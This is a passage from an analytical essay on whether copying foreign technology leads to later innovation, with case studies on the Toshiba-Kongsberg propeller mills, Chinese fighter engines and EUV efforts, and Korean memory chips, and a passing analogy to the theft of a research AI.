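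A more serious limitation is that no plant received training without new equipment, so the comparison shows what training adds to new machines but not what the same teachers could have achieved with old ones.

### What made a gain last

If a study of the Chinese plants had covered only the first seven years, the equipment-only transfer would have looked like a success. A better test of whether a copier's gain will last is what the copier does once its copied machines become obsolete.

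Of the three, only East Germany stole its technology. China had willing teachers, and American firms had legal permission to make German products. Like the gains at Chinese plants that received equipment but no training, the gains from spying were useful for several years and needed constant renewal. Workers at Tangshan seem to have been too poorly trained to learn from a foreign design, but that doesn't explain the East German result, because East German industry had its own engineers and patents. The more it stole, the less it patented. The Chinese plants that received training employed more engineers over time and gave them new processes to develop. It seems to matter whether managers use copied technology in place of their own research or have their engineers do research on it.

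The East German study could also have missed a gradual gain in growth. It looked for effects within about three years and allowed each industry its own long-run trend, so it would have counted any gain from engineers' slowly improving skills as part of that trend. The fall in patents makes such a gain unlikely but does not rule it out. German reunification in 1990 ended any chance to follow East German industry for 40 years under the same conditions.

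The Chinese result may not strictly be a gain in invention. Foreign steelmakers were already using the oxygen process and continuous casting, so the trained plants may mainly have become faster at imitation, which in the catch-up model cannot produce a lead by itself. Giorcelli and Li compared Chinese plants with one another and did not measure how far they were behind the best foreign mills, so a plant could have gained 1% a year on untrained Chinese plants while falling further behind Japanese ones.

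## The Toshiba–Kongsberg machine tools: do acquired production tools multiply?

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union illegally bought eight Japanese milling machines that could cut ship propellers with great precision. The Pentagon blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines much harder to hear. The purchase resembles the theft of a research AI more closely than copying a bomb or a computer does, because the machines make other things.

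A production tool can increase its owner's output, and some tools can also help make more tools. Suppose a navy has eight mills that each cut ten propellers a year. It gets 80 propellers a year for as long as the mills last. If each mill could also build another mill every year, the navy would have 64 mills after three years and could cut 640 propellers a year. Soviet industry could have multiplied its mills like this only by learning to build them. A stolen AI could multiply more directly, since a thief can copy it onto more chips and use it to design a better AI.

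### The sale

In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes five contracts negotiated in 1981. Toshiba Machine would supply four mills, with service and spare parts for five years. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, would supply the numerical controllers (the computers that guide the cutting) and software for designing and making propellers.

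Each mill was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). The mills had nine axes, the separate directions in which a machine can move or turn the cutter and the metal. CoCom's rules prohibited selling the Soviet bloc tools with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model to help improve Leningrad's electricity supply, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were for simpler machines. Nobody at the Japanese ministry noticed that the machine shipped was not the one on the licence. The four mills cost $17.4 million. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis mills, disguised as drilling machines, for another $10.7 million.

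Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the first four mills, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the machines and consult Toshiba Machine's experts. At least two of the mills went to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* reports that Soviet technicians watched each day's work there, repeated it nearby at night, and came back exhausted the next morning.

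Japanese officials said the sale came to light because Kazuo Kumagai, who had run Wako Koeki's Moscow office, demanded money in December 1985 to keep quiet and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had worked out from clues that the sale had happened. A Detroit newspaper made the sale public in April 1987. Toshiba then hired an American law firm to investigate, and the firm's report described silenced whistle-blowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

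Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers at the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban the company's products for two to five years. Large American companies that depended on Toshiba's parts lobbied against the ban. By the following year Congress had almost removed the punishment from the bill (Los Angeles Times, *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba*). Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison term for export violations from three years to five, and planned to more than double its licence inspectors. A Tokyo court fined the company $15,000 (Los Angeles Times, *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*). Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities.

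### How precise milling quiets a propeller

Cavitation is one of the two main ways a submarine's propeller makes noise. A moving blade lowers the water pressure on one side, and if the pressure falls far enough, the water forms bubbles of vapour that make noise when they collapse. Imprecise cutting leaves ripples and bumps that create spots of especially low pressure, so a rough blade starts to cavitate at a lower speed.

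The other noise comes from the propeller turning in the submarine's wake. The fin and rudders leave the water moving unevenly, so the force on each blade changes as it turns. A seven-bladed propeller turning twice a second sends out 14 pulses a second, a steady tone that a listener can pick out from the random noise of the sea. Wrubel quotes an acoustics expert who said that one watt of sound from a propeller in the Strait of Gibraltar could be heard off Virginia.

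Curved blades soften the pulses because they enter the disturbed water a little at a time. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) attributes the odd sickle-shaped propellers on some foreign submarines to the wake. Such blades curve and twist in several directions at once, and a machine that can tilt its cutter as well as move it can follow their surface closely. Computer control also makes the blades match. A blade that differs from the other six adds its own tone at two pulses a second.

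However, a milling machine only cuts the shape it is programmed to cut. The Soviet shipyards also needed a quiet propeller design, which may be why they bought Kongsberg's software along with the machines.

### Did the mills quiet the submarines?

A Pentagon source told the Christian Science Monitor that, according to a secret American assessment, the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. The United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years to counteract that gain, about a thousand times what the Soviet Union paid for the eight mills. Other estimates of the damage varied widely, from $1 billion to $100 billion.

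Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the mills arrived. National Security Journal's *Russia’s Victor III-Class Submarine Has a Message for the U.S. Navy* describes the Victor III as a quiet submarine that shocked the US Navy in the late 1970s. Hideo Aoki, a Japanese defence critic, dated the general improvement to about 1980. Kumagai said that the first four mills were not fully installed and tested until autumn 1984, by which time the Soviet Union had already launched submarines of its newest classes, the Sierra and the Akula. The naval analyst Norman Polmar therefore thought it "highly unlikely" that the mills had helped to quiet those classes. He pointed to other improvements, such as quieter reactor cooling pumps and mountings that absorbed engine vibration.

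The launch dates don't settle the matter, because a navy can put a new propeller on a finished submarine. Most other ways of quieting a submarine have to be part of its original design. Toshiba said its staff had seen French propeller mills in the Soviet Union in 1983, which suggested that its own machines had added little. American government sources replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* that submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". That is hard to reconcile with the Victor III's earlier improvement, unless they meant a second one. American officials first thought the nine-axis machines had made submarine propellers, then decided that the five-axis machines had, and that the larger nine-axis machines were for aircraft carriers.

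Much of the improvement may have started with an earlier theft. John Walker, who had served on US Navy submarines, ran a family spy ring that sold naval secrets to Moscow for nearly two decades. According to Wrubel, the ring warned the Soviet Union that Americans could track its submarines by their propeller noise, and Soviet officials then began looking for better mills. The U.S. Naval Institute reported a suggestion that the Soviet navy had known about Western quieting methods for years, but used them only after Walker's information forced it to accept how noisy its submarines were. If so, the most valuable thing the Soviet Union stole was the knowledge that its submarines were easy to hear, because it gave the navy a reason to work on every source of noise.

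Polmar expected the mills to let the Soviet navy make good propellers faster and more cheaply, and possibly to make them quieter. His view is probably closer to the truth than a gain of seven to ten years. The American assessment was secret, so outsiders could not check how it had separated the mills' effect from everything else the Soviet navy was doing.

### Did Soviet industry learn to build them?

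The Soviet navy had little need to copy the mills. The U.S. Naval Institute noted that, unlike most smuggled equipment, they were extremely useful without being duplicated, since one or two could make enough propellers to affect the naval balance. King's College London's account of the affair mentions no Soviet copy, although a military factory could have built one in secret.

The Soviet technicians who repeated the installation at night were learning to assemble and run the machines. They had foreign teachers, unlike the workers at the Chinese steel plants that received only equipment, but running a mill teaches little about designing one. The Soviets also needed their suppliers after the sale. The Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine for later supplying parts and software, because the sale of the mills was too old to prosecute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives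 Guilty in Export Case*. The order for four more mills is weaker evidence of dependence, because Toshiba Machine made that deal before the first mills were running, when Soviet engineers had not yet had a chance to copy them.

Purchases from other suppliers provide better evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that Norwegian police found French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. If Soviet factories had learned from the first few machines how to build comparable ones, the Soviet Union would have had less reason to keep buying them illegally.

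Soviet industry had replaced imports before. Goble (2021) reports that the Soviet-made share of the country's machine tools rose from 34% in 1930 to 91% by 1937. By the 1980s only Japan and Germany produced more machine tools, yet the Soviet Union still imported some of the most advanced kinds, including computer-controlled ones. Electronics may explain why. A 1930s lathe was mostly metal, but a nine-axis mill also needs a fast, reliable computer, which Soviet factories had trouble making.

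The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* also says that Soviet engineers lacked design experience and so might be unable to improve on the imported machines they studied. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to keep lagging in new technology while it relied on imports for its most advanced civilian equipment.

Buying less from abroad did not solve the problem either. The CIA's *The Soviet Machine-Building Complex* reports that Soviet orders for Western machinery stayed fairly low under Mikhail Gorbachev, and that most of his machine-building targets for 1986–90 were unattainable. The imports may therefore have been more a symptom of weak design and manufacturing than a cause.

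The mills could still have made Soviet propeller designers more inventive. A designer can try a new blade on a computer-controlled mill by changing the program, while older methods might require new templates and weeks of hand finishing. It is unclear whether Soviet designers used the mills this way. If they did, the gains from the purchase compounded in propeller design, but the country remained dependent on foreign machine tools.

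After 1991 the Russian machine-tool industry collapsed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments and Japan restricted sales of advanced machine tools, and Russian factories turned to Chinese suppliers and to Western machines resold through other countries. The collapse of the 1990s might have destroyed even a strong domestic industry, so this dependence is not proof that the Soviet purchases were a mistake.

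### China and the ASML machine

China is now trying to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, a production tool it has never been able to buy. The machine uses light to print the finest circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the EUV machines that chipmakers use, and says it has never sold one to China. Each costs about $250 million and weighs about 180 tons, and ASML needed nearly two decades to perfect them before commercial use in 2019, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*.

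In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, according to the Reuters story in Daily Sabah, *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025). They worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). These details come from one investigation that relied on unnamed sources.

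The Chinese project has people with inside knowledge of the original machine, and the Defense Science Board ranked such people well above equipment as a way to transfer technology. But China cannot replicate a prototype that depends on salvaged parts until its suppliers can make those parts. NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China’s Project Manhattan?* reports that by mid-2026 the machine had produced EUV light but no commercially viable chips, and that its builders still had problems with precision optics, reliability and consistency. The government's target for making chips is 2028, though Asia Times reports that Reuters's sources thought 2030 more realistic. Those dates would put China about 9 to 11 years behind the first commercial use of ASML's machines.

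A Chinese startup has separately shown a 15-watt EUV light source with 90% domestic components, but *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* (Tom's Hardware) describes it as years from viability. In October 2026, Chinese claims of a breakthrough led Jo (2026) to ask how close the country really was, in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

China has made more progress with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can also make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun producing them and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026)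 compares the five machines a year with ASML's 130. If Chinese chipmakers can use them for routine production, China will have learned to build a tool it used to import, which Soviet industry apparently never did with the propeller mills.

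## Chinese fighter aircraft and jet engines: what happens with parts that resist copying?

By the mid-2000s China could build its own version of a Russian fighter, but it kept buying Russian fighter engines for most of the next two decades. The same state-owned industry worked on both the airframe (the body, wings and tail) and the engine over the same years, with help from the same supplier. A general weakness in Chinese engineering would have held back both, so the engine probably lagged mostly because it is harder to copy.

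### Copying the airframe

China began buying the Su-27, one of Russia's best fighters, in the early 1990s. A few years later it bought a licence to assemble 200 of them in Shenyang as the J-11. The factory assembled about 100 from Russian kits, then dropped the arrangement and built the J-11B, which kept the airframe but had Chinese electronics and was meant to have Chinese engines. Russia complained that the licence did not allow this. By then the Shenyang workers had spent years assembling the aircraft with Russian help, much as the steelworkers at Baotou had learned on Soviet furnaces.

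China had no licence for the J-15, its first carrier fighter. Around 2001 it bought an unfinished prototype of the Su-33, the carrier version of the Su-27, from Ukraine. The Aviationist (2024) describes the J-15 as heavily reverse-engineered from the Su-33, with modifications. According to Xinhua's *Powering up China's "flying shark" J-15 carrier-based fighters*, the J-15 first flew in August 2009 and first landed on a carrier in November 2012. Its first flight came about eight years after the prototype arrived. The Soviet original had landed on a ship in 1989, 23 years before the J-15 did, but China had no prototype to study for more than half of that time.

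China also stole American designs. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, worked with Chinese military officers who hacked American defence companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he told them whom to target, which files to take and why the information mattered. The group claimed to have taken 630,000 files on the C-17 transport aircraft, and it also targeted the F-22 (The Register, 2016). Su pleaded guilty in 2016 and received a 46-month sentence (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*).

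The guilty plea establishes the theft but doesn't show what Chinese designers did with the files. China's Y-20 transport looks much like the C-17 and first flew in 2013, but the project began several years earlier, apparently before the theft. Even if the files helped, the first Y-20s still flew on Russian engines of a 1970s design.

A missing engine can also change the aircraft around it. China's J-35 stealth fighter resembles the American F-35, but has two smaller engines where the F-35 has a single very powerful one. China had no engine of that power when it designed the J-35, so a closer copy would have been underpowered. (Navies also like the safety of a second engine, so this may not be the only reason.)

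### Why a turbine blade is hard to copy

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. Engineers call the burner and the turbine the hot section. In a modern fighter engine, the gas reaching the first turbine blades is hotter than the melting point of their metal. The blades also spin so fast that each one pulls outward with a force of several tonnes. This load slowly stretches the hot metal, which is called creep, and eventually the blade cracks or rubs against the casing.

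Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and when hot it tends to creep and crack along the boundaries between them. Makers of turbine blades avoid this by growing each blade as a single crystal. They pour a nickel alloy into a ceramic mould and draw the mould slowly out of the furnace, so that the metal solidifies from one end and one crystal fills the blade. A ceramic core inside the mould leaves winding channels in the metal. The engine blows cooler air through these channels and out of tiny holes to form a thin film over the blade's surface. A ceramic coating keeps out more of the heat.

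A copier with a foreign engine can saw a blade in half, measure the cooling channels and analyse the alloy. But the blade does not show how fast the mould left the furnace, how the maker kept the core from shifting, or how many blades the maker threw away for each good one. The copier has to work these out by trial and error, and a badly made blade may work perfectly for its first few hundred hours.

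Small errors greatly shorten a blade's life. By one rule of thumb, a blade that runs 30 °C hotter than intended lasts half as long. At 100 °C too hot it would last about a tenth as long, so an engine that should run for 4,000 hours between overhauls would need one after 400. Steve Russell, who runs advanced projects at the engine maker GE Aerospace, described a gap of about the same size in September 2025, when he said that Chinese engines last hundreds of hours before an overhaul and American ones thousands, FlightGlobal reported. His company sells the American engines and so he might favor them, but it also wanted money for new ones, which gave him a reason to play up Chinese progress.

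Finding out what is wrong also takes a long time. If a fighter flies 200 hours a year, a fault that develops after 1,000 hours takes five years to appear in normal service. Engineers can run an engine day and night on a test stand, but a stand does not reproduce every strain of real flying. After changing the design, they have to wait again to see whether the change worked.

### The WS-10 and the engine it replaced

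In the 1980s, China started work on the WS-10, which was meant to match engines such as the Russian AL-31F. StrategyPage's *China Wins A Big One* (2010) says that Russia refused to license the AL-31F, so China stole as much of the technology as it could. Other accounts trace the core of the WS-10 to a Franco-American airliner engine that China bought in the early 1980s. In either case, Chinese engineers had AL-31Fs to examine from 1992, when the first Su-27s arrived.

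The first WS-10s appeared on J-11s in 2004, according to StrategyPage's *Chinese Engines Travel A Trail Of Tears* (2014). After repeated trouble with quality and performance, the air force was satisfied enough by the start of 2010 to put the engine into production. That year China said the WS-10 would replace the Russian engine in its J-10 fighter, but shortly afterwards it ordered another 123 of the Russian engines. StrategyPage is a military news site that gives few sources, but if the order is real, it is better evidence than the announcement of what the air force thought of the WS-10.

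Meta-Defense (2020) reports that poor reliability kept the WS-10 on twin-engine fighters until early 2020, when photographs showed one on a single-engine J-10C in air force colours. China then had nearly 500 J-10s. If each had flown 150 hours a year on a WS-10 that failed once every 10,000 hours, the air force would have had seven or eight engine failures a year, most of which would probably have destroyed the aircraft. When an engine fails on a twin-engine J-11, the pilot can usually fly home on the other, and engineers can then take the failed one apart. The twin-engine fighters therefore let China gain experience with an engine it did not yet trust.

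The navy's fighters were the last to switch to Chinese engines. In 2022 an operational J-15 appeared with WS-10s, and The War Zone's *China’s J-15 Naval Fighter Is Now Powered By Locally Made Engines* took this as a sign of full confidence in the engine at sea. But in 2025 Chinese state television showed a new J-15T, the version for catapult launches, at the factory with Russian engines. UA.News' *China reportedly fits J-15T fighters with domestic WS-10 engines*, relaying the South China Morning Post, says that photographs taken before the 2026 Zhuhai air show showed WS-10s on a J-15T with a navy serial number. A carrier engine has to withstand salt air, catapult launches and hard landings, so the navy had good reason to wait. As with the J-10 in 2010, early reports that the Chinese engine had replaced the Russian one were several years premature.

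### What still flies on foreign engines

By late 2026, newly built J-10s, J-16s, J-20s and J-35s all had Chinese engines. The J-20 stealth fighter had appeared in public with Chinese engines in 2021, according to Global Times' *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S*. The J-35 was still using a stopgap engine. Defense News' *China unveils J-35A and other new fighters at Zhuhai Airshow* (2024) identifies it as the WS-21 and its planned replacement as the WS-19. FlightGlobal counts the WS-19 among China's less mature designs.

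The J-20 is also getting a more powerful engine, the WS-15. VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* reports that new J-20As at the Chengdu factory have the WS-15's distinctive nozzles, and that the aircraft is in series production with that engine. The article puts each engine's thrust at about 19 tonnes, compared with 14 or 15 for the WS-10s in earlier J-20s. That would be more than each of the F-22's engines produces and slightly less than the F-35's. The thrust figures are outside estimates, and they don't show how long the engine lasts.

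Even if the estimates are right, China has not narrowed the gap with the leaders much. The WS-10 went into production about 25 years after comparable Russian and American engines entered service in the mid-1980s. The WS-15 went into production about 21 years after the F-22 entered service. China has largely stopped needing foreign fighter engines, but its own are still about two decades behind the best.

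China still depends on Russian engines for its older aircraft. Narayanan (2024), in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development*, wrote that China continued to rely heavily on imported Russian engines. The same year, The War Zone reported in *China’s J-15T Enhanced Carrier-Based Flanker Officially Unveiled* that this reliance had ended. The War Zone was referring to the latest production fighters, whereas Narayanan also counted the D-30KP, which powers transports and bombers. China's first large, fuel-efficient military engine, the WS-20, now powers a tanker version of the Y-20, so the transports have begun to switch to Chinese engines too.

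*Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's imports of major arms were 72% lower in 2021–25 than in 2016–20. China dropped out of the ten largest importers for the first time since 1991–95, although Russia still supplied 66% of its imports. The figures do not list engines separately. But Siemon Wezeman, who worked on them, said in 2025 that engines and helicopters were the biggest things China had still been importing from Russia, according to Civic IDEA's *China’s declining arms imports reflect growth in military self-reliance*. Much of the recent fall is therefore probably in engines.

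Russia may also have had fewer engines to sell, since the war in Ukraine has forced it to keep more of the weapons it produces (The Korea Times, 2026). But if that were the main reason for the fall, Chinese factories should have run short of engines, and they kept building fighters quickly. Defense News estimated that China had probably built more than 300 J-20s by late 2024, which would have taken at least 600 engines.

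China has made much less progress with airliner engines. Its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with LEAP engines, which GE and the French company Safran make together. In 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese intelligence officers and eight other people over a hacking campaign from 2010 to 2015. The targets included a French company developing an airliner engine with an American partner, and several American firms that made parts for the engine. The description fits the LEAP. Prosecutors said a Chinese state company was working on a comparable engine at the time. China plans to replace the LEAP with its own CJ-1000A.

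Ten years after the last of those break-ins, the C919 still depended on the LEAP. The US government suspended engine sales for the aircraft in the spring of 2025 and allowed them again that July, showing that it could still halt production. Airlines also need far more durable engines than air forces do. An airliner may fly 3,000 hours a year, and an engine that lasted 500 hours would need an overhaul every two months.

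### The Soviet copy of the Nene

Copying a jet engine was once much easier. In the spring of 1946 Moscow ordered 20 British jet engines, a mix of Rolls-Royce Nenes and smaller Derwents. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviet Union might be making copies in as little as three to five years, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Britain eventually delivered 35 Nenes and 30 Derwents anyway.

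Bevin was about right. By October 1949 the Soviet Union was producing an almost exact copy of the Nene, and its squadrons were flying MiG-15 fighters powered by it. FlightGlobal reported that a junior minister told Parliament Britain's lead in jet engines had been about five years in 1946. The government thought the sale had cut that lead by about two years.

The hot section was the difficult part even then. Soviet engineers measured the Derwent and drew plans fairly quickly, but struggled to match the nickel-chromium alloy that kept its blades from creeping. Once they had a substitute, they were close to a working engine, because the blades of the time were solid metal, with no cooling channels or special crystal structure to reproduce. Air forces also accepted engines that wore out after a few hundred hours or less.

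Soviet designers soon developed the Nene into a more powerful engine, the VK-1, and by the mid-1950s the newest Soviet fighters and bombers had engines of Soviet design. The Nene probably explains only part of this apparent compounding. Arkhip Lyulka had been designing his own jet engines since before the war, and he continued while other bureaus copied the British ones. His bureau later designed the AL-31F, which China spent so long trying to replace. As with the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet government had kept a domestic design going alongside the copied one.

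China's jet engine industry began with a copy of that copy, a version of the VK-1 that a factory in Shenyang produced in 1956. For roughly the next three decades, nearly all Chinese fighters used versions of Soviet engines. Soviet designers moved from copying to their own engines within about ten years, but Chinese designers did not, even though they had far more engines to copy. Political upheaval disrupted Chinese research for much of that time, so copying may not have been what held them back.

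### What ended the reliance on Russia

China had foreign engines to study, including the AL-31F and the Spey, a British fighter engine it licensed in 1975. Rolls-Royce helped China build its first Speys, but it still took China until about 2003 to make the engine entirely from Chinese parts.

India has had similar access with a worse result. An Indian factory makes a version of the AL-31F under licence. India began developing its own engine, the Kaveri, in the 1980s, but the fighter it was meant for flies on American engines. George and colleagues say that India's recent orders, including combat aircraft, point to continued and probably growing reliance on foreign arms suppliers. India spent much less on engines than China did, and it had no large fleet to test the Kaveri in. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that building a Russian engine does not by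 itself teach a country to design one.

China's spending on jet engines rose a lot around 2010. By 2011 the state aircraft group AVIC was planning to invest 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in engine research over five years. In 2016 the government moved the engine makers into a new company with 50 billion yuan of registered capital. China was also building hundreds of fighters, which gave the engine factories steady orders and a supply of worn engines to learn from. Russell cited this demand and the number of engineers China employs as reasons Chinese engines were improving.

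The timing suggests that money and flying hours mattered more than copying. Chinese engineers had AL-31Fs for 18 years before the WS-10 went into full production, and the air force trusted the WS-10 in a single-engine fighter about ten years after that, once spending had risen. However, the same dates would also fit engineers slowly gaining skill from the 1980s and happening to get results in the 2010s. Espionage also continued throughout. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former GE engineer, Xiaoqing Zheng, of conspiring to steal turbine technology for China. Nobody outside the Chinese programme can say how many failed experiments such thefts helped China avoid. Copying probably made the WS-10 cheaper to develop, but without the spending and the years in service it would probably still be unreliable.

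Buying Russian engines also helped. It let China build modern fighters while the WS-10 was still failing, and Russia's poor after-sales service and reluctance to share technology gave Chinese leaders a reason to keep funding an alternative. China could also switch gradually, because its air force could put a WS-10 into a few J-11s and keep Russian engines in the rest. Soviet computer users would have had to give up their software to leave IBM's design.

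China relied on Russian fighter engines for about three decades, but its engineers became better at designing engines during that time, so the dependence was not locked in. This would have been hard to tell in 2010, when China ordered 123 more Russian engines just after announcing a replacement for them.

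## Japan, South Korea and Taiwan: how copying firms came to originate

In 1983 the South Korean conglomerate Samsung developed its first modern memory chip, using technology licensed from an American company. It was then about four years behind the world's leaders, and by 1992 it had caught up.

Samsung and similar firms in East Asia started by buying licences, hiring engineers who had worked abroad and taking foreign products apart. As far as anyone knows, they stole little of this early technology, although courts later heard cases over stolen chip secrets. Many of them had willing teachers, which a thief usually lacks. Their history is evidence that a firm can copy first and invent later, but not that stolen drawings alone would have been enough.

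Japan was the first of the three to make this shift. Its electronics firms licensed the transistor and other American inventions in the 1950s and 1960s. From 1976 to 1980 the government subsidised joint chip research by Hitachi, NEC, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi and Toshiba. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *半導体の歴史* gives even more credit to two other laboratories run by groups of these companies, where rivals exchanged techniques and all of them improved. S. Ran Kim's *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics* (1997) reports that nearly every American company had stopped making dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), a computer's main working memory, by the mid-1980s.

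### Samsung's entry into memory chips

South Korea had been in the chip business since 1965, but mostly as a place where foreign companies assembled parts. *A study on the process model of knowledge absorptive capacity* (Ali and Park, 2012) describes an early exception, a chip company that former Motorola engineer Ki-Dong Kang founded in Korea in 1974. It soon ran short of money and Samsung bought it. Korean engineers got their first experience of designing and producing chips from Kang.

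In February 1983 Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided to invest heavily in memory chips. His company chose DRAMs because the market was large and the Japanese had shown that a latecomer could succeed in it. DRAMs are also fairly simple to design, so their makers compete mainly on yield, the share of finished chips that work. That suited Samsung, which was weak in design but had long experience in reverse engineering and improving production.

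Samsung licensed the technology for 64K and 256K DRAMs (memory chips holding about 64,000 and 256,000 bits) from Micron, an American firm, and bought other memory technology from Sharp of Japan. Korea had too few qualified engineers, so Samsung opened a subsidiary in Silicon Valley, which developed chips for the Korean factory to mass-produce. Samsung had a 64K chip by November 1983, nine months after Lee's decision. It also built a factory in six months instead of the usual two or three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Chip Talk] Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*. Micron helped with Samsung's 256K chip, while Samsung's American subsidiary developed one on its own, according to the company's published history (Samsung, 2012).

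Samsung entered the DRAM market just before prices collapsed. A 64K chip cost about $3 in mid-1984 and $0.30 a year later. By the end of 1986 Samsung had lost about $250 million on chips. Most chip companies would have had to give up, but Samsung covered the losses with profits from telecommunications and consumer electronics and kept building factories.

A trade dispute then helped Samsung. In 1986 the United States made Japan agree to stop selling chips below cost, and in 1987 it announced duties on Japanese products. Japanese firms cut production just as American computer makers needed more memory. S. Ran Kim cites an estimate that Samsung recovered five years of investment within one year. Without the agreement Samsung might have run out of money, so its success was partly luck.

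### The lag from one chip to the next

Ali and Park reproduce a comparison by the Korean management scholar Linsu Kim of when the first American or Japanese company and the first Korean company developed each generation of DRAM. Each generation holds four times as much data as the one before.

| DRAM generation | First in the US or Japan | First in Korea | Korean lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1979 | 1983 | 4 years |
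| 256K | 1982 | 1984 | 2 years |
| 1M | 1985 | 1986 | 1 year |
| 4M | late 1987 | early 1988 | 6 months |
| 16M | early 1990 | mid-1990 | 3 months |
| 64M | late 1992 | late 1992 | none |
| 256M | mid-1995 | early 1995 | ahead |

The leading firms took about 13 years to get from the 64K chip to the 64M chip. Korean firms took about 9, so they moved roughly 1.4 times as fast. Soviet computer makers, by comparison, took at least as long to copy their second family of IBM computers as their first.

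The dates are inexact, partly because it is unclear what counts as developing a chip. S. Ran Kim dates Samsung's development of the 1M chip to 1985. ETRI, the state institute that coordinated work on the 4M chip, dates that chip to February 1989 and puts the lag at a year in its account, *Jump to becoming the World’s Greatest Semiconductor Superpower*. Samsung began mass-producing the 4M chip only at the end of 1989, well over a year after reportedly developing it.

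Sales followed much the same pattern. Samsung became the world's largest seller of DRAMs in 1992, according to figures The Elec cites from the research firm Dataquest. In 2010 it made 41% of the world's DRAMs, and Hynix, which grew out of Hyundai's chip business, made another 21%.

A firm that catches up with the leaders and then passes them must by then be inventing at least as fast as they are. Samsung was making this shift from copying to inventing when it developed its 4M DRAM chip. A DRAM stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor, and by this generation there was no longer room to lay the capacitor flat. Engineers could build it down into the silicon or stack it on top, and the leading firms disagreed about which was better, so Samsung had no settled design to copy. It chose stacking in 1987, partly because stacked chips were easier to repair, and its 4M chip matched the quality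 of Japanese ones.

### What the Korean firms still bought

In 1994 South Korean chipmakers imported 91% of their production equipment, about half of it from Japan. They relied on foreign suppliers as heavily as any copier that had become dependent, yet they were inventing at a rising rate. A Hyundai researcher told S. Ran Kim that importing was an advantage, because Korean firms could choose the best Japanese and American machines while Japanese chipmakers tended to stay with their usual suppliers. He was defending his own company's practice, but Korean yields were very good. The Soviet Union could not have followed this strategy, because CoCom restricted what it could buy.

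Korean firms were much weaker outside memory. In 1993 memory made up 85% of Korean chip production but less than 28% of world demand, and Korean makers hardly featured in microprocessors. A manager at Goldstar, now LG, blamed the years of buying foreign components: "we assembled them, but we never designed or created the system from the beginning". His explanation is close to the argument that copying leaves design skills unused. The production skills Samsung built up were enough for it to lead in DRAMs because production matters most there.

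Even within memory, the firm that sells the most chips is not necessarily the one that originates the most technology. Shin (2015) finds that Samsung overtook Toshiba in the market for NAND flash, the memory in phones and memory cards, but that Toshiba seemed to remain about as capable of developing it. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan credits NEC with proposing synchronous DRAM, which became the standard kind after the 64M generation.

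Hyundai's early experience shows that a licence alone can be worth little. It began with static memory chips to avoid competing with the Japanese, but these were harder to make, and few worked. It then licensed designs from Vitelic, a small American company, but never got a yield above 30% with the 256K design. From 1986 Hyundai made 256K chips under contract for Texas Instruments, which taught it the manufacturing process it had lacked. By 1988 it had the best yields in Korea. Goldstar waited until 1989 and then licensed its technology from Hitachi. All three companies were among the first in the world to mass-produce 16M chips. They had started with different designs from different suppliers, so the choice of design probably mattered less than their ability to pay for years of practice.

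### From RCA to TSMC

Taiwan's electronics companies were too small to absorb losses of hundreds of millions of dollars on chips, so the government did the early learning itself. In 1973 it founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). Pan Wen-yuan, an engineer at the American company RCA, assembled a council of Chinese and Taiwanese-American engineers to advise it.

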